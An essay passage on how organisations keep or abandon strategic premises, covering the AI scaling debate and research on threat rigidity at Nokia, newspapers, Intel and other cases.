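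The success of 2012 depended on a lot of data and computing power, and many developers came to believe that more of both would bring more capable models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into a stronger premise, that adding data and chips would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person at nearly everything. He called this premise misguided.

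Marcus had some support from people who wanted scaling to work. In November 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen said that current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". That month Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. (Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text.) Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reminded an audience that scaling laws are observations, not laws of physics.

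To judge these reports, it helps to know what the scaling law predicted. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a model's error in predicting text falls as a power of the computing used to train it:

error ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the error by only about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times as much. Developers who used ten times the computing power and got a modest improvement were getting roughly what the law predicted. Weak returns count against the law only if they were smaller than it predicted, and few public reports contained enough detail to tell.

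Marcus's best example was Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. Musk said it had used 15 times the computing power of Grok 2, but when Marcus tried it, it invented an earthquake in Montana and couldn't label the parts of a bicycle. By the formula above, 15 times the computing power reduces the error by about 13%, so anyone who believed the law should have expected plenty of mistakes. The mistakes are much better evidence against the belief that scaling alone would soon make models reliable than against the law.

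By then developers were already changing the belt of auxiliary assumptions. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (September 2024) described OpenAI's o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever the model did when it succeeded at a task. o1 wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering. It solved 74% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to reason, which gave developers two new ways to use computing power.

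This change passes Lakatos's test fairly well. OpenAI published it before most of the reports of a ceiling, so it wasn't an excuse invented in response to them, and it implied that more spending of the new kind would bring more gains. Marcus expected some improvement but doubted it would be enough. He pointed out that companies were demonstrating these models mostly on mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers and so produce unlimited training data. He didn't expect the method to work well on open-ended problems.

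Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single index of AI capabilities. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1) and 167 in September 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on Astra. It rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and by nearly 25 in the next 21. If AI had reached a ceiling at the end of 2024, the second gain should have been much smaller than the first.

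The index can't separate the effect of computing power from the effects of better methods and data, which improved at the same time. Many of its tests also have answers that a computer can check, so it doesn't fully resolve Marcus's doubt about open-ended problems. Still, someone who gave the premise odds of 4 to 1 in favour in early 2024 and lowered them to 2 to 1 after the reports of weak returns would have been right to persist, and should have raised the odds again since.

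The surviving premise is that more computing power brings more capable models as long as developers keep finding good ways to use it. Developers stopped relying on the version Marcus attacked, which held that pre-training on more data with more chips is enough. He deserves credit for arguing in March 2022 that the scaling laws might not hold forever and that predicting words was not the same as comprehension.

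The surviving version of the premise is harder to refute, which should worry people who believe it. If any new training method counts as another way of using computing power, almost any progress will seem to confirm the premise. Believers could fix this by naming a result that would count against it, such as two years in which spending on computing power doubled and the best scores hardly moved. Investors must also assume that customers will pay enough to cover the cost. Marcus expected price wars and unreliability to prevent this, and predicted "a major correction, possibly soon". No such correction had come by October 2026, but a rising capability index doesn't settle whether one will.

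### The sceptics' own premise

Marcus and other sceptics also have a core belief, roughly that systems trained to predict text lack a kind of understanding that more training of the same sort won't supply. They can protect it from evidence just as developers can protect theirs. Whenever a model passes a test that was supposed to require understanding, a sceptic can say that the test didn't require it.

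Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, worked on neural networks through their unfashionable years, and when Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, LeCun joined in the mockery. But he has long doubted that language models in particular can reach human-level intelligence. He thinks that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that an intelligent system needs a "world model", an internal model it can use to predict the effects of its actions.

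Some of LeCun's predictions were admirably specific. In a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that if you push a table, an object on it obviously moves too, but that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, ordinary language models were correctly answering what happens to the object. LeCun had offered the predicted failure as evidence for his view, so the models' success should count against it, though he could reply that they had learned to talk about tables without understanding them.

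He also argued that errors accumulate. If a model has a probability *e* of going irrecoverably wrong at each word, the probability that an answer of *n* words stays correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 words has almost none. But reasoning models generally got better at hard problems as they wrote more, when by this formula they should have got worse. The formula applies only if a model can't recover from a mistake, and these models often detect their mistakes and go back.

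Marcus, one of the sceptics, can reply that reinforcement learning and long reasoning were new ideas, of the kind he had said would be necessary, and that models still make things up. In September 2026 he still disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. His reply is fair on pure scaling. But in February 2025 he also described the companies' results as mild improvements, which is hard to defend after the 18 months that followed.

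LeCun hasn't changed his conclusion either. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He can point out that teenagers learn to drive in about twenty hours while machines need vastly more practice, and that success at mathematics is weak evidence of an ability to handle the physical world, where nobody supplies the right answer. His position is reasonable, and two failed arguments don't refute it, but they should have made him less confident. It is unclear from his published remarks whether they did.

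Unlike most critics of language models, LeCun has a rival research programme with its own predictions. In 2025 he and colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained mainly on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is a small success of the kind Lakatos asked for. The developers should become less confident in their approach if world models learn ordinary household work well before systems built on language models do, and LeCun should become less confident in his if the language-model systems learn it first.

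## Whether threat makes organisations narrower or more willing to change

The four accounts make different predictions about an organisation whose results are falling:

| Account | Information | Control | Investment | Belief in the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat rigidity | Managers use fewer sources and simpler messages | Decisions move to fewer, more senior people | Managers cut costs but keep up familiar activities | Survives, because few people notice the evidence against it |
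| Commitment and inertia | Bad news stays with junior staff, as in good years | Little changes | More goes to the old business, especially from those who chose it | Survives, because people defend it or never revisit it |
| Search | Managers look for more, starting close to the problem | No firm prediction | Money moves to new and riskier projects | Weakens late, after nearer solutions fail |
| Reasonable persistence | Managers seek whatever could settle the question | No firm prediction | Continues while the expected income exceeds the cost | Weakens a little with each setback |

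Researchers testing threat rigidity have mostly studied information and control, because that is where it differs most clearly from the other accounts. Its prediction about investment is nearly the opposite of the search account's. Belief is the hardest to test. Researchers can count messages and money, but to track a belief they would have to ask managers, both before and after the trouble started, how sure they were of a premise.

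### Threatened groups in the laboratory

In an early test published in 1985, Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly studied 24 groups playing Tycoon, a management simulation. Groups under threat used less information, as the theory predicts, but they didn't hand control to fewer people. The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because a study of 24 groups can reliably detect only fairly large differences. Groups formed for a game may also have no obvious superior to hand control to.

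In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) told each of 78 men at a US Navy technical school that he would be working with a partner, whom he saw on a screen. The partner was a recording of either Lieutenant Webster, who outranked him, or Seaman Webster, whom he outranked. For each of 25 slides, the man chose which of two checkerboard patterns had more white in it. He then saw his partner's choice, which was usually different, and made a final decision. The slides gave no basis for choosing, so a man who changed his answer was deferring to his partner.

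The experimenters told each man in half the conditions that some tear gas would enter the room during the task, and that only his own final score would count for the team. They did not release any gas. Without the threat, men with a senior partner gave way in 43% of disagreements, and men with a junior partner in 27%. With the threat, the figures rose to 59% and about 40%.

Under threat, the higher-ranking men gave way to their junior partners more often, by nearly as much as the lower-ranking men did. This directly contradicts the theory that threat concentrates control at the top, under which the higher-ranking men should have given way less often. The gap between the ranks was 16 percentage points without the threat and 18 with it, a difference well within chance. However, the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real widening of ten points.

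Driskell and Salas offer two explanations. People unsure of a judgement compare it with someone else's, and they may want to do this more when the stakes rise. They may also want to share the blame. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't separate the effects of fear and responsibility, because the same men faced the gas and had to answer for the team's score. An executive in a failing company usually faces both, so separating them matters less for understanding organisations than for understanding the psychology.

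A more serious limitation is that the partner's opinion appeared on the screen every time. The experiment measured whether people accept advice under stress, but nobody had to decide whether to offer it. Failures in aviation often come from that decision. In a 1971 simulator study that Driskell and Salas cite, captains pretended to be partly incapacitated on the final approach, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer didn't take over. In an emergency, a captain may be more willing than usual to listen but hear nothing because his crew have also become more deferential.

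Training the juniors to speak up doesn't necessarily solve this. In another experiment, lower-status people who had received assertiveness training contributed somewhat more, but the higher-status people reacted with hostility. The researchers also recount an incident in which a captain answered a copilot's repeated flight advisories with "Just look out the damn window." They recommend training the whole crew together.

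The result may also depend on size. A man with one partner has nobody else to consult, whereas the head of a large organisation can choose among hundreds of sources and may respond to stress by relying on a trusted few. Driskell and Salas raise this possibility themselves, and it means that constriction of control could still occur in companies even if it doesn't happen in pairs. A frightened chief executive might listen more carefully to close advisers while hearing less from everyone else. That would make a failing premise harder to notice, since the contrary evidence usually reaches sales staff and engineers first.

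### Threat, cohesion and reputation

Threat could make a group decide badly without narrowing anyone's attention. In the first experiment in *group effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues gave some groups a shared label, to make them feel like a group, and threatened their members' self-esteem. Groups that experienced both made the poor decisions that Janis associated with groupthink. In the third experiment, groups under the same conditions made better decisions when they had an excuse ready in case they did badly.

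An excuse would help if the members were protecting the group's good name, because a group that can blame something else for a failure has less need to insist that its first idea was right. It is hard to see why an excuse would help if the trouble were overload or tunnel vision, although it might also calm people down, which would be compatible with threat rigidity. So some of what looks like rigidity under threat may be the self-justification that the commitment account describes, triggered by a threat to the group's image.

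*Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* compared threat and cohesion, the rival explanations of groupthink, in a simulated conflict between groups. Groups whose members came to feel much more threatened became worse at solving problems, whether or not they also became more cohesive. Groups with high and rising cohesion also got worse, regardless of how threatened they felt. Both factors seem to matter, and cohesion is probably more than a by-product of threat. But poor problem solving could also have caused the feeling of threat, since a group that is solving its problems badly has good reason to feel threatened.

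### Outside the laboratory

In *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001) tested the distinction between losing resources and losing control that George and colleagues later applied to legitimacy. Prospect theory predicts that a manager who expects to lose money will take risky action outside the organisation, such as entering a new market, whereas the threat-rigidity account predicts that a manager who feels they are losing control will turn inwards and act cautiously, such as by tightening the budget.

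Threats had the effects that the two literatures predicted, though some of these effects depended on the organisation's characteristics. Opportunities didn't have the predicted effects, which counts against treating threat and opportunity as two ends of one scale. The results also suggest that the threat-rigidity and search accounts could each be right about a different kind of setback. Managers may experiment when profits fall and they think they can reverse the fall, but freeze spending when a regulator or a much larger competitor causes an equal fall.

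China's block on Wikipedia on the mainland in October 2005 provided an unusually clean test of constriction of control. It suddenly cut off many contributors to the Chinese-language edition, while others, in places such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, could continue editing. Some articles lost most of their editors and others hardly any. In *Shocking the Crowd* (2017), Ark Fangzhou Zhang and colleagues used this variation to study how the editing of each article changed.

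On articles that lost editors, activity fell, people argued less and a smaller core did more of the work. The authors interpreted this as support for threat rigidity. The block affected editors because of where they lived, not how they performed. This gives the research design an advantage over most company studies, because a failing company that centralises may have been badly run to begin with.

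Still, some of the change need not have been a reaction to danger. If six people share the work on an article equally and three stop editing, each remaining editor's share rises from a sixth to a third without them doing anything differently. Arguments also become rarer when there are fewer people to argue with. But centralisation increased most in articles that lost a moderate share of their editors, and one would expect a purely mechanical effect to be largest where the most editors had gone. So behaviour probably changed too.

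It is less clear whether that change was constriction of control. Nobody can order Wikipedia's volunteers to stop editing, so the core editors may have done more because the others did less. Similarly, a manager might work longer hours and make more of the decisions after half her department has left, without anyone having given her more control out of fear.

Amabile and Conti studied a more familiar threat, job cuts, by surveying employees of a large high-technology company before, during and after a major downsizing. Creativity fell during the cuts, along with most of the working conditions that support it, and recovered modestly afterwards. Amabile later told the magazine Fast Company that the cuts had removed a quarter of a division of 6,000 people over 18 months, and that creativity was still well down five months after they ended.

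Downsizing also breaks up teams and leaves the survivors with more work, either of which could reduce creativity even without fear. But Amabile told Fast Company that waiting for the cuts was even worse than the cuts. People who are still waiting have not yet lost colleagues, so this is better evidence that fear reduced creativity than the overall decline is. The study followed one company and did not compare the division with a similar one that kept its staff, although the partial recovery makes an unrelated long-term decline a less likely explanation.

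An organisation can also become narrower through its choice of whom to keep. *Creativity during threat to organizational survival*, by Halinski, Boekhorst and colleagues, is about the survivors of downsizing. A follow-up analysis in the paper indicated that the kind of creativity managers prefer can affect how they rate employees whose ideas are incremental. If ratings then decide who stays, a company could lose a certain kind of idea even if none of the remaining employees change.

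None of this research measured belief in a strategic premise. When creativity drops, an organisation will probably produce fewer alternatives to its strategy, which makes the premise harder to revise. But engineers who stop proposing new products may also have lost faith in the old ones.

### Fear at Nokia

*Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), by Timo Vuori and Quy Huy, is the best-known study of fear in a company whose strategy is failing. Vuori and Huy interviewed 76 people, including top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts, to find out how Nokia, then the world's largest maker of mobile phones, lost the smartphone market between 2005 and 2010.

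At Nokia, top managers feared competitors and shareholders, while middle managers feared top managers and, to some extent, each other. After Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, top managers pressed their subordinates to respond quickly without fully explaining how serious the outside threat was. Middle managers didn't see the reason for the pressure, but they were afraid of looking unambitious or losing their positions, so they promised more than they could deliver and kept quiet about the problems with Symbian, Nokia's operating system.

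Top managers therefore thought Symbian was in better condition than it was. They also favoured phone models that could reach the shops soon over the slower work of building a better operating system. Nokia's premise was roughly that it could improve Symbian fast enough to compete, and the people with the best evidence against this had strong reasons not to share it.

The Nokia case supports the claim that threat restricts information, but not through overload, the mechanism in the original theory. Top managers were paying attention to both Apple and Symbian, but they were getting bad information about Symbian. The model of a project manager reporting to head office explains this quite well. If she is likely to be humiliated or dismissed for admitting trouble, her interests diverge further from the company's, and she reports more failing projects as "on track".

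Nokia also shows that managers can feel threatened before their organisation's results fall. In 2007 its top managers were already alarmed, though the company was still very profitable. A study that used poor performance as a sign of threat, as many do, would have counted Nokia as unthreatened that year.

The interviews have an obvious weakness, because people were explaining a defeat that everyone already knew about. "I was afraid to say so" is a more sympathetic explanation for a false report than "I thought it would be fine" or "I wanted the budget". Top managers had a similar reason to say that their subordinates had misled them. But these motives favour different accounts, and the two groups still described much the same pattern, which makes it more credible than either group's account would be alone.

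Nokia's defeat also had causes other than fear. Symbian was old software designed for less powerful devices, and Nokia had to compete with Apple and Google, which were much better at software. Nokia could still have lost even if its managers had been completely frank with each other.

### Gilbert's newspapers

Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) explains how people could look at the same threatened company and disagree about whether it was rigid. Gilbert used company records and 62 interviews to study how eight American newspaper organisations responded to the internet. The internet especially threatened newspapers' classified advertisements, because people could search for jobs, cars and flats far more easily online.

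Gilbert separated two kinds of inertia that earlier researchers had tended to treat as one. Resource rigidity is a failure to change what an organisation invests in, as when a newspaper refuses to pay for a website. Routine rigidity is a failure to change how the organisation uses what it invests, as when a newspaper builds an expensive website and fills it with yesterday's printed stories.

The newspapers invested little in online publishing until their managers came to see it as a threat to the existing business. Then they committed a lot of money, although the return was uncertain. Threat therefore overcame resource rigidity, as the search account and prospect theory would predict. This contradicts the common view that threatened companies hoard cash.

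But the same threat made routines more rigid. Managers of the printed paper took closer control of the online venture. They experimented less, because they felt they had to respond at once and on a large scale. They also relied on existing resources, especially the newspaper's articles and advertising sales staff. The resulting websites were largely copies of the printed newspaper.

Much as Staw, Sandelands and Dutton predicted, control tightened and people fell back on well-learned responses. Their theory also predicted that organisations under threat would economise, which these newspapers did not do. A researcher who measured only spending would have concluded that threat makes organisations change, even though the editorial meetings suggested the opposite.

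For most of these newspapers, the extra spending also left the strategic premise alone. They had spent heavily on the internet, but on the assumption that people online would want a newspaper and that advertisers would pay to appear in it. Polaroid behaved rather similarly when it put a large share of its research budget into digital imaging while its executives kept asking where the film was. (Polaroid doesn't fit Gilbert's whole argument, though, because it set up its electronic imaging unit in 1981, long before digital cameras threatened its sales.)

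Some of the newspapers did loosen their routines. They involved people from outside the newspaper business in their decisions, and these outsiders helped persuade them to set up the online venture as a separate unit. People in that unit, who didn't have to protect the printed paper, began to see the internet as an opportunity and tried new kinds of content and new ways of earning money. Meanwhile, managers in the parent company still felt threatened and remained willing to pay for the venture. Gilbert therefore proposed resolving the conflict between funding and flexibility by having the parent company see the internet as a threat while the separate unit sees it as an opportunity.

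This arrangement is plausible but somewhat fragile. The parent company funds the venture because it fears something that the venture's staff find exciting, and the staff will probably eventually want to do something that takes customers from the newspaper. Whoever then decides between the two businesses will need a view on which premise is right. Separation postpones that decision and may produce better evidence for making it.

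Gilbert also studied only eight companies, all newspapers in the same period, and a researcher reading interviews after the event may assume that any company that spent a lot of money felt threatened. He explained changes in investment and routines rather than survival. He published when American newspapers' advertising revenue was close to its peak, and it more than halved over the following decade. His study couldn't have shown whether the separate ventures left their parent companies any better prepared for that decline.

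### The same question in bookshops and phone companies

König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, tried to repeat Gilbert's study in other industries. They followed companies in book retailing and telecommunications over a long period. According to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest of the research by the business school ESCP, these were German booksellers and European mobile phone companies.

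In their first attempt, König and colleagues found cases that Gilbert's theory couldn't explain. As ESCP describes that theory, a company will invest in a new technology if and only if it sees the technology as a threat. Some of the booksellers and phone companies did not behave this way. The researchers concluded that "threat" combined two perceptions that can vary separately. One is whether managers expect a gain or a loss from the new technology, and the other is how much control they feel they have over what happens.

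According to the paper's abstract, when expected loss and perceived control were considered separately, an expected loss led managers to release money only if they felt a moderate degree of control. For example, a bookseller is most likely to spend on an online shop if she thinks she might lose a third of her customers but could keep most of them by acting now. If she thinks online shops will ruin her whatever she does, she has no reason to build one, and if she feels completely in control, she has no reason to hurry.

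An expected gain could also lead organisations to commit money, provided that managers thought the technology was particularly relevant and felt strongly that they could control it. This contradicts Gilbert's account, in which a sense of opportunity came too late to explain the investment. It also fits badly with Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber's study, in which opportunities did not have their predicted effects. However, a researcher who asked only about opportunity in general might miss an effect that depends on a strong sense of control.

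In Gilbert's newspapers, threat led managers to spend more but also made routines more rigid. König and colleagues found that when managers expected a loss and felt little control, routines could become rigid because the company did not invest. A phone company that won't pay for new staff or new systems, for example, will run any new service with the old ones. A company whose managers feel too little control may therefore be rigid in both its spending and its routines, while a company like Gilbert's newspapers may be rigid only in its routines.

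Gilbert's remedy of setting up separate units held up best. These units again came to see the new technology as a gain and as something they could control, and they experimented more. The replication adds the explanation that people in a separate unit develop their own identity. Someone who sees herself as a member of an online start-up has less reason to ask how a new service will affect the shops than someone who sees herself as a bookseller.

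*Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, the study's entry in FORRT's database of replications, records the outcome as mixed, which seems fair. The distinction between resource and routine rigidity held up, as did the case for separate units, but the claim that threat is both necessary and sufficient to release money did not.

The revised theory is more plausible than the original, but König and colleagues developed it from the same cases that it explains. The "moderate control" condition is especially convenient because, if a company that expects a loss doesn't invest, a researcher can say that its managers must have felt too much control or too little. A proper test would require defining moderate control in advance, measuring it in companies whose response is still unknown, and seeing which of them invest.

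ESCP concludes that managers should shape how people talk about a change. They can present it as either a loss or a gain to get funding for it, while also managing how much control people feel they have. This might well work, but the same technique can also get funding for a project that deserves none. A board's alarm or excitement about online bookselling, for example, has little to do with whether customers will keep visiting shops.

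### How well the theory has held up

Threat rigidity is more popular than one would expect from its testing record. In 2025, DeBode, Mazzei and two colleagues reviewed more than four decades of work on the theory. They complain that researchers using it have not kept to its assumptions and core arguments, and that its development has been limited.

Suppose a researcher finds that unprofitable firms launch fewer products and cites threat rigidity as the explanation. The firms may simply have run out of money. Nearly every account in the table is compatible with this finding, so to support threat rigidity the researcher would need to show that managers saw a threat, that they then used less information or concentrated control, and that this is why they launched fewer products.

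The review also recommends studies that follow effects over time and across individuals, groups and organisations. These would help with the theory's oldest problem, whether it describes one process at three levels or several processes with similar results. The evidence so far favours several processes. Nokia's middle managers hid bad news to protect themselves, laboratory groups made poor decisions because they were protecting their image, and Wikipedia's remaining editors may have done more of the work mainly because others had left. Any of these could lead an organisation to use less information or rely on fewer people, but a remedy for one needn't help with the others. For example, an excuse for failure might have made Nokia's middle managers more honest, but it would not have helped a Wikipedia article that had lost its editors.

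The claim about information is the best supported of the theory's main parts, mainly by evidence from Tycoon and Nokia. That support is only moderate, partly because satisfied people, like threatened ones, consult fewer critics.

The evidence that threat centralises control is weaker. Work on Chinese Wikipedia became more concentrated, and newspaper managers tightened their control over their online ventures, but the Tycoon groups didn't centralise and the higher-ranking Navy students did the reverse of what the theory predicts. Threat may centralise control only in large organisations with a real hierarchy, and laboratory experiments are least informative about those.

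Threatened organisations seem to fall back on well-learned responses more often in their routines than in their spending. They can put large sums into something new, particularly when their managers think they still have some control, and then run it in the old way. This also helps to explain why the performance-feedback studies find a small average shift towards change as results worsen. Many of those studies count research budgets and new projects, which Gilbert's newspapers would have increased.

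How the theory applies to strategic premises is mostly inferred from these findings. People who use less information will plausibly be slower to notice that a premise is failing, but the studies measured messages, decisions, creativity and money, so managers' confidence in the premise has to be guessed from what they did. The Nokia interviews come closest to measuring that confidence, and they suggest that top managers kept their faith in Symbian largely because frightened people told them it was justified.

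## When organisations revise a premise

Some organisations do give up a strategic premise while they still have the money to act on a new one. Researchers have credited this to leaders who keep adjusting their beliefs, to budget rules that work whatever the leaders believe, to new executives and to stopping rules. Each explanation has some evidence, but Polaroid judged new projects by their margins and hired a chief executive from outside, and still kept its premise.

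### Two railroads and their letters to shareholders

Around 1950 the Chicago and North Western and the Rock Island were similar railroads in the American Midwest. Both were losing freight to lorries, and a regulator controlled their rates and made it hard to close loss-making lines. The Rock Island went bankrupt in 1975 and stopped running trains in 1980. The North Western stayed in business until a larger railroad, the Union Pacific, bought it in 1995.

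Pamela Barr, Larry Stimpert and Anne Huff compared the two companies in a 1992 paper. To learn what the managers had believed at the time, they used 25 years of each company's letters to shareholders. They drew the statements of cause and effect in these letters as maps. A sentence such as "heavy snow reduced our earnings" becomes an arrow from snow to earnings, with a minus sign. By comparing one year's map with the next, they could see which causes the managers had added, dropped or connected differently.

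Managers at both railroads noticed that conditions were changing. The North Western's managers also connected the changes to what their company was doing, and they kept revising those connections. Their later letters gave more weight to things they could control, such as costs and productivity. The Rock Island's managers drew much the same connections for years before changing them substantially. According to Barr and her colleagues, the important difference was in working out what the new conditions meant for the strategy, more than in noticing them.

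This is some of the best evidence on premises because it tracks stated beliefs over time, which studies of spending can't do. It also suggests that a company can put all the contrary evidence in its annual report and still do nothing about it. But a chairman writes to shareholders partly to keep his job, so he may blame the weather even when he knows it isn't the problem.

Two railroads are also too few to show that changing beliefs saved one of them. Ben Heineman took control of the North Western in 1956 after a fight for shareholders' votes, so the company's beliefs changed partly because different people were writing the letters. The Rock Island spent more than ten years waiting for regulators to approve a merger with the Union Pacific. While its managers expected a rich partner to take over, they had a reason not to rethink the business. The regulators approved the merger with conditions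 in 1974, and the Union Pacific then withdrew.

### Intel's exit from memory chips

By the time Intel's leaders changed their minds about memory chips, the company had already moved most of its production away from them. Intel was founded in 1968 and made its name with dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold a computer's working data. Robert Burgelman, a Stanford professor, studied the company for twelve years. His book *Strategy Is Destiny* describes a company's official strategy as its top managers' theory of why it has succeeded and will succeed again, which is close to a strategic premise.

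Intel's leaders thought of it as a memory company. Andy Grove, then its president, later recalled that this view rested on the beliefs that Intel developed its manufacturing technology by making memory chips and that customers wanted a supplier with a full range of products. In a passage from his book quoted by Commoncog, Grove writes that even after ten years "Intel still stood for memories". According to Stanford GSB (1996), many top managers still saw Intel this way when its share of the DRAM market had fallen to 2 or 3%. At the end of 1984 they had to decide whether to leave the market. The teaching case *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (Burgelman, 2005) describes a company that still considered DRAMs critical, although they had been a minor part of its product mix for five years.

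The factories had been following a different rule, which was to give priority to the products that earned the highest margin per wafer. Wafers are the thin silicon discs on which chips are made in batches, and a factory can process only so many a month. Suppose a wafer yields either 200 memory chips that each sell for $2 more than they cost, or 100 microprocessors that each sell for $20 more. The memory wafer earns $400 and the microprocessor wafer earns $2,000, so the planners make microprocessors whether or not they think of Intel as a memory company.

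As Japanese firms pushed down the price of memory, the planners gave it fewer wafers. Lécuyer (2019), in *Confronting the Japanese Challenge*, summarises Burgelman's conclusion that middle managers had in effect chosen in 1983 and 1984 to leave the DRAM market, and that Grove and Gordon Moore, the chief executive, endorsed the choice later. Top managers didn't allocate research money by the same rule. They kept funding the development of new memory chips even as the factories had less and less room to make them.

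Grove and Burgelman concluded from this that companies should put the burden of proof on any manager who asks to give up immediate profit for "strategic reasons". At Intel, those managers were defending memory, whereas at Polaroid they wanted a digital camera. The Polaroid executives who preferred 70% on film to 38% on a camera were applying much the same rule as Intel's planners, but there it protected the old premise because the old product still earned more.

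*Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change*, which turns Burgelman's theory into a computer simulation, explains why this is likely to happen often. A new business that can't use the company's existing skills usually looks unprofitable until someone has paid to build it up. Spending too much too early weakens the old business whose profits fund the new one, but if the company spends too little, the new business takes longer to support itself. Intel avoided most of this problem because microprocessors were already profitable when its memory business failed.

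Burgelman raised the possibility that Intel was lucky. Its factories could at first switch fairly easily from DRAMs to other chips, whereas a newspaper can't use its presses to run a website. He also doubted that a faster exit would have been better, because the delay may have kept the company from changing too quickly. This is possible, but the delay coincided with very bad results. Earnings fell to one cent a share in 1985, and Intel lost $173 million in 1986, according to Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*. Nobody can know how Intel would have done with an earlier exit, and not all of the loss came from memory chips.

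Lécuyer gives a less flattering account of Intel's leaders. In the 1970s Intel made money by being first with complicated chips and charging high prices for them, so it could be profitable even though it manufactured them badly. Often only 10 to 20% of the chips on a production line worked, and the equipment sat idle about four-fifths of the time. When Japanese firms began to win customers, Intel's leaders blamed government subsidies, cheap capital and Japan's closed home market. Executives at nearby National Semiconductor saw the Japanese as a major threat by 1977, and within a few years they understood that Japanese firms were succeeding mainly because they manufactured better. Intel's leaders took longer to understand this, even though in 1980 Intel couldn't fill its orders for DRAMs and had to send customers to Japanese suppliers.

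The margin rule did not help with this belief, because it compared Intel products with one another, and they all came from the same inefficient factories. Intel improved its quality and yields in the early 1980s, but it reformed production thoroughly only after prices collapsed in 1985. Craig Barrett, the new head of manufacturing, then had the company adopt Japanese equipment and methods and standardise its factories. By the early 1990s they were as productive as those of its main Japanese competitors. Lécuyer considers this reform necessary for Intel's recovery, along with the move to microprocessors and the decision to stop licensing other firms to make its newest microprocessor. The timing of the reform fits the search account fairly well, since Intel's leaders examined their factories closely only when results became intolerable.

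Intel was much faster to revise a different premise, that its customers were computer manufacturers. In 1994, someone found a small flaw in its Pentium processor. Chip makers treated such flaws as routine, and Intel at first declined to replace the chips unconditionally. That made sense under the old premise, but Intel had spent years advertising directly to the public, who now expected to be treated like customers. After several weeks of uproar, Intel offered to exchange every flawed chip. The evidence was public and came from people Intel needed, and acting on it didn't require closing a business. The early evidence about memory was much easier to dismiss, since some of it came from managers who said they had been treated with derision in Japan.

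Intel's success with microprocessors later caused the same kind of trouble, so revising a premise once does not seem to make the next revision easy. Burgelman describes Grove's years as chief executive as a rare case of a leader setting a clear aim and getting a whole company to pursue it. By the late 1990s, Intel was struggling to combine that discipline with the ability to develop new businesses. In *Strategy as Vector and the Inertia of Co-evolutionary Lock-in*, Burgelman (2002) argues that Intel and the personal computer market had grown together so successfully that the company found it hard to move into other markets.

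### New leaders

Grove described the moment when he and Moore finally changed their minds. In mid-1985 he asked Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore said he would take Intel out of memory chips. Grove asked why the two of them shouldn't walk out of the door, come back in and do it themselves.

In 1990, Sydney Finkelstein and Donald Hambrick tested something close to the idea that newcomers find it easier to revise a premise. They studied 100 organisations in the computer, chemical and natural gas distribution industries, and measured how much each changed the way it spent its money from year to year, for example on research and advertising. Organisations whose top managers had served together for longer changed less, and their spending and performance were closer to their industry's average. These effects were strongest where managers had the most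 freedom to act.

Managers' tenure mattered most where they had real choices, which suggests that at least some of the inertia comes from the people in charge, not only from customers and routines. However, a board has little reason to replace a team whose strategy is working, so stability may produce long tenure as well as result from it. Changes in spending are also a poor guide to belief. Polaroid would have counted as quite changeable by that measure, because it put a large share of its research budget into digital imaging.

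The finding about industry averages may matter more for premises. If long-serving managers mostly follow their industry, they will probably drop a premise at about the same time as their competitors. A newcomer hired from a competitor may be no quicker to drop it, because she probably learned the same premise there.

In a 1984 article, Paul Nystrom and William Starbuck argued that top managers who remember past successes often can't see a crisis properly. They said an organisation has to unlearn its old beliefs before it can adopt new ones, and that the quickest way is to remove the people who hold them. They preferred replacing top managers as a group to replacing them one at a time, since a single newcomer tends to learn the views of the colleagues who stay. One of their examples was Facit, a Swedish company that made excellent mechanical calculators and kept concentrating on them as electronic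 ones took over. In the early 1970s Electrolux bought Facit and installed new management, and the company recovered.

Electrolux gave Facit money and a parent company as well as new managers, so the example can't show which of these saved it. Nystrom and Starbuck didn't count the companies that dismissed their managers and collapsed anyway. Penn Central's board dismissed its leading executives too late for any successor to prevent the bankruptcy.

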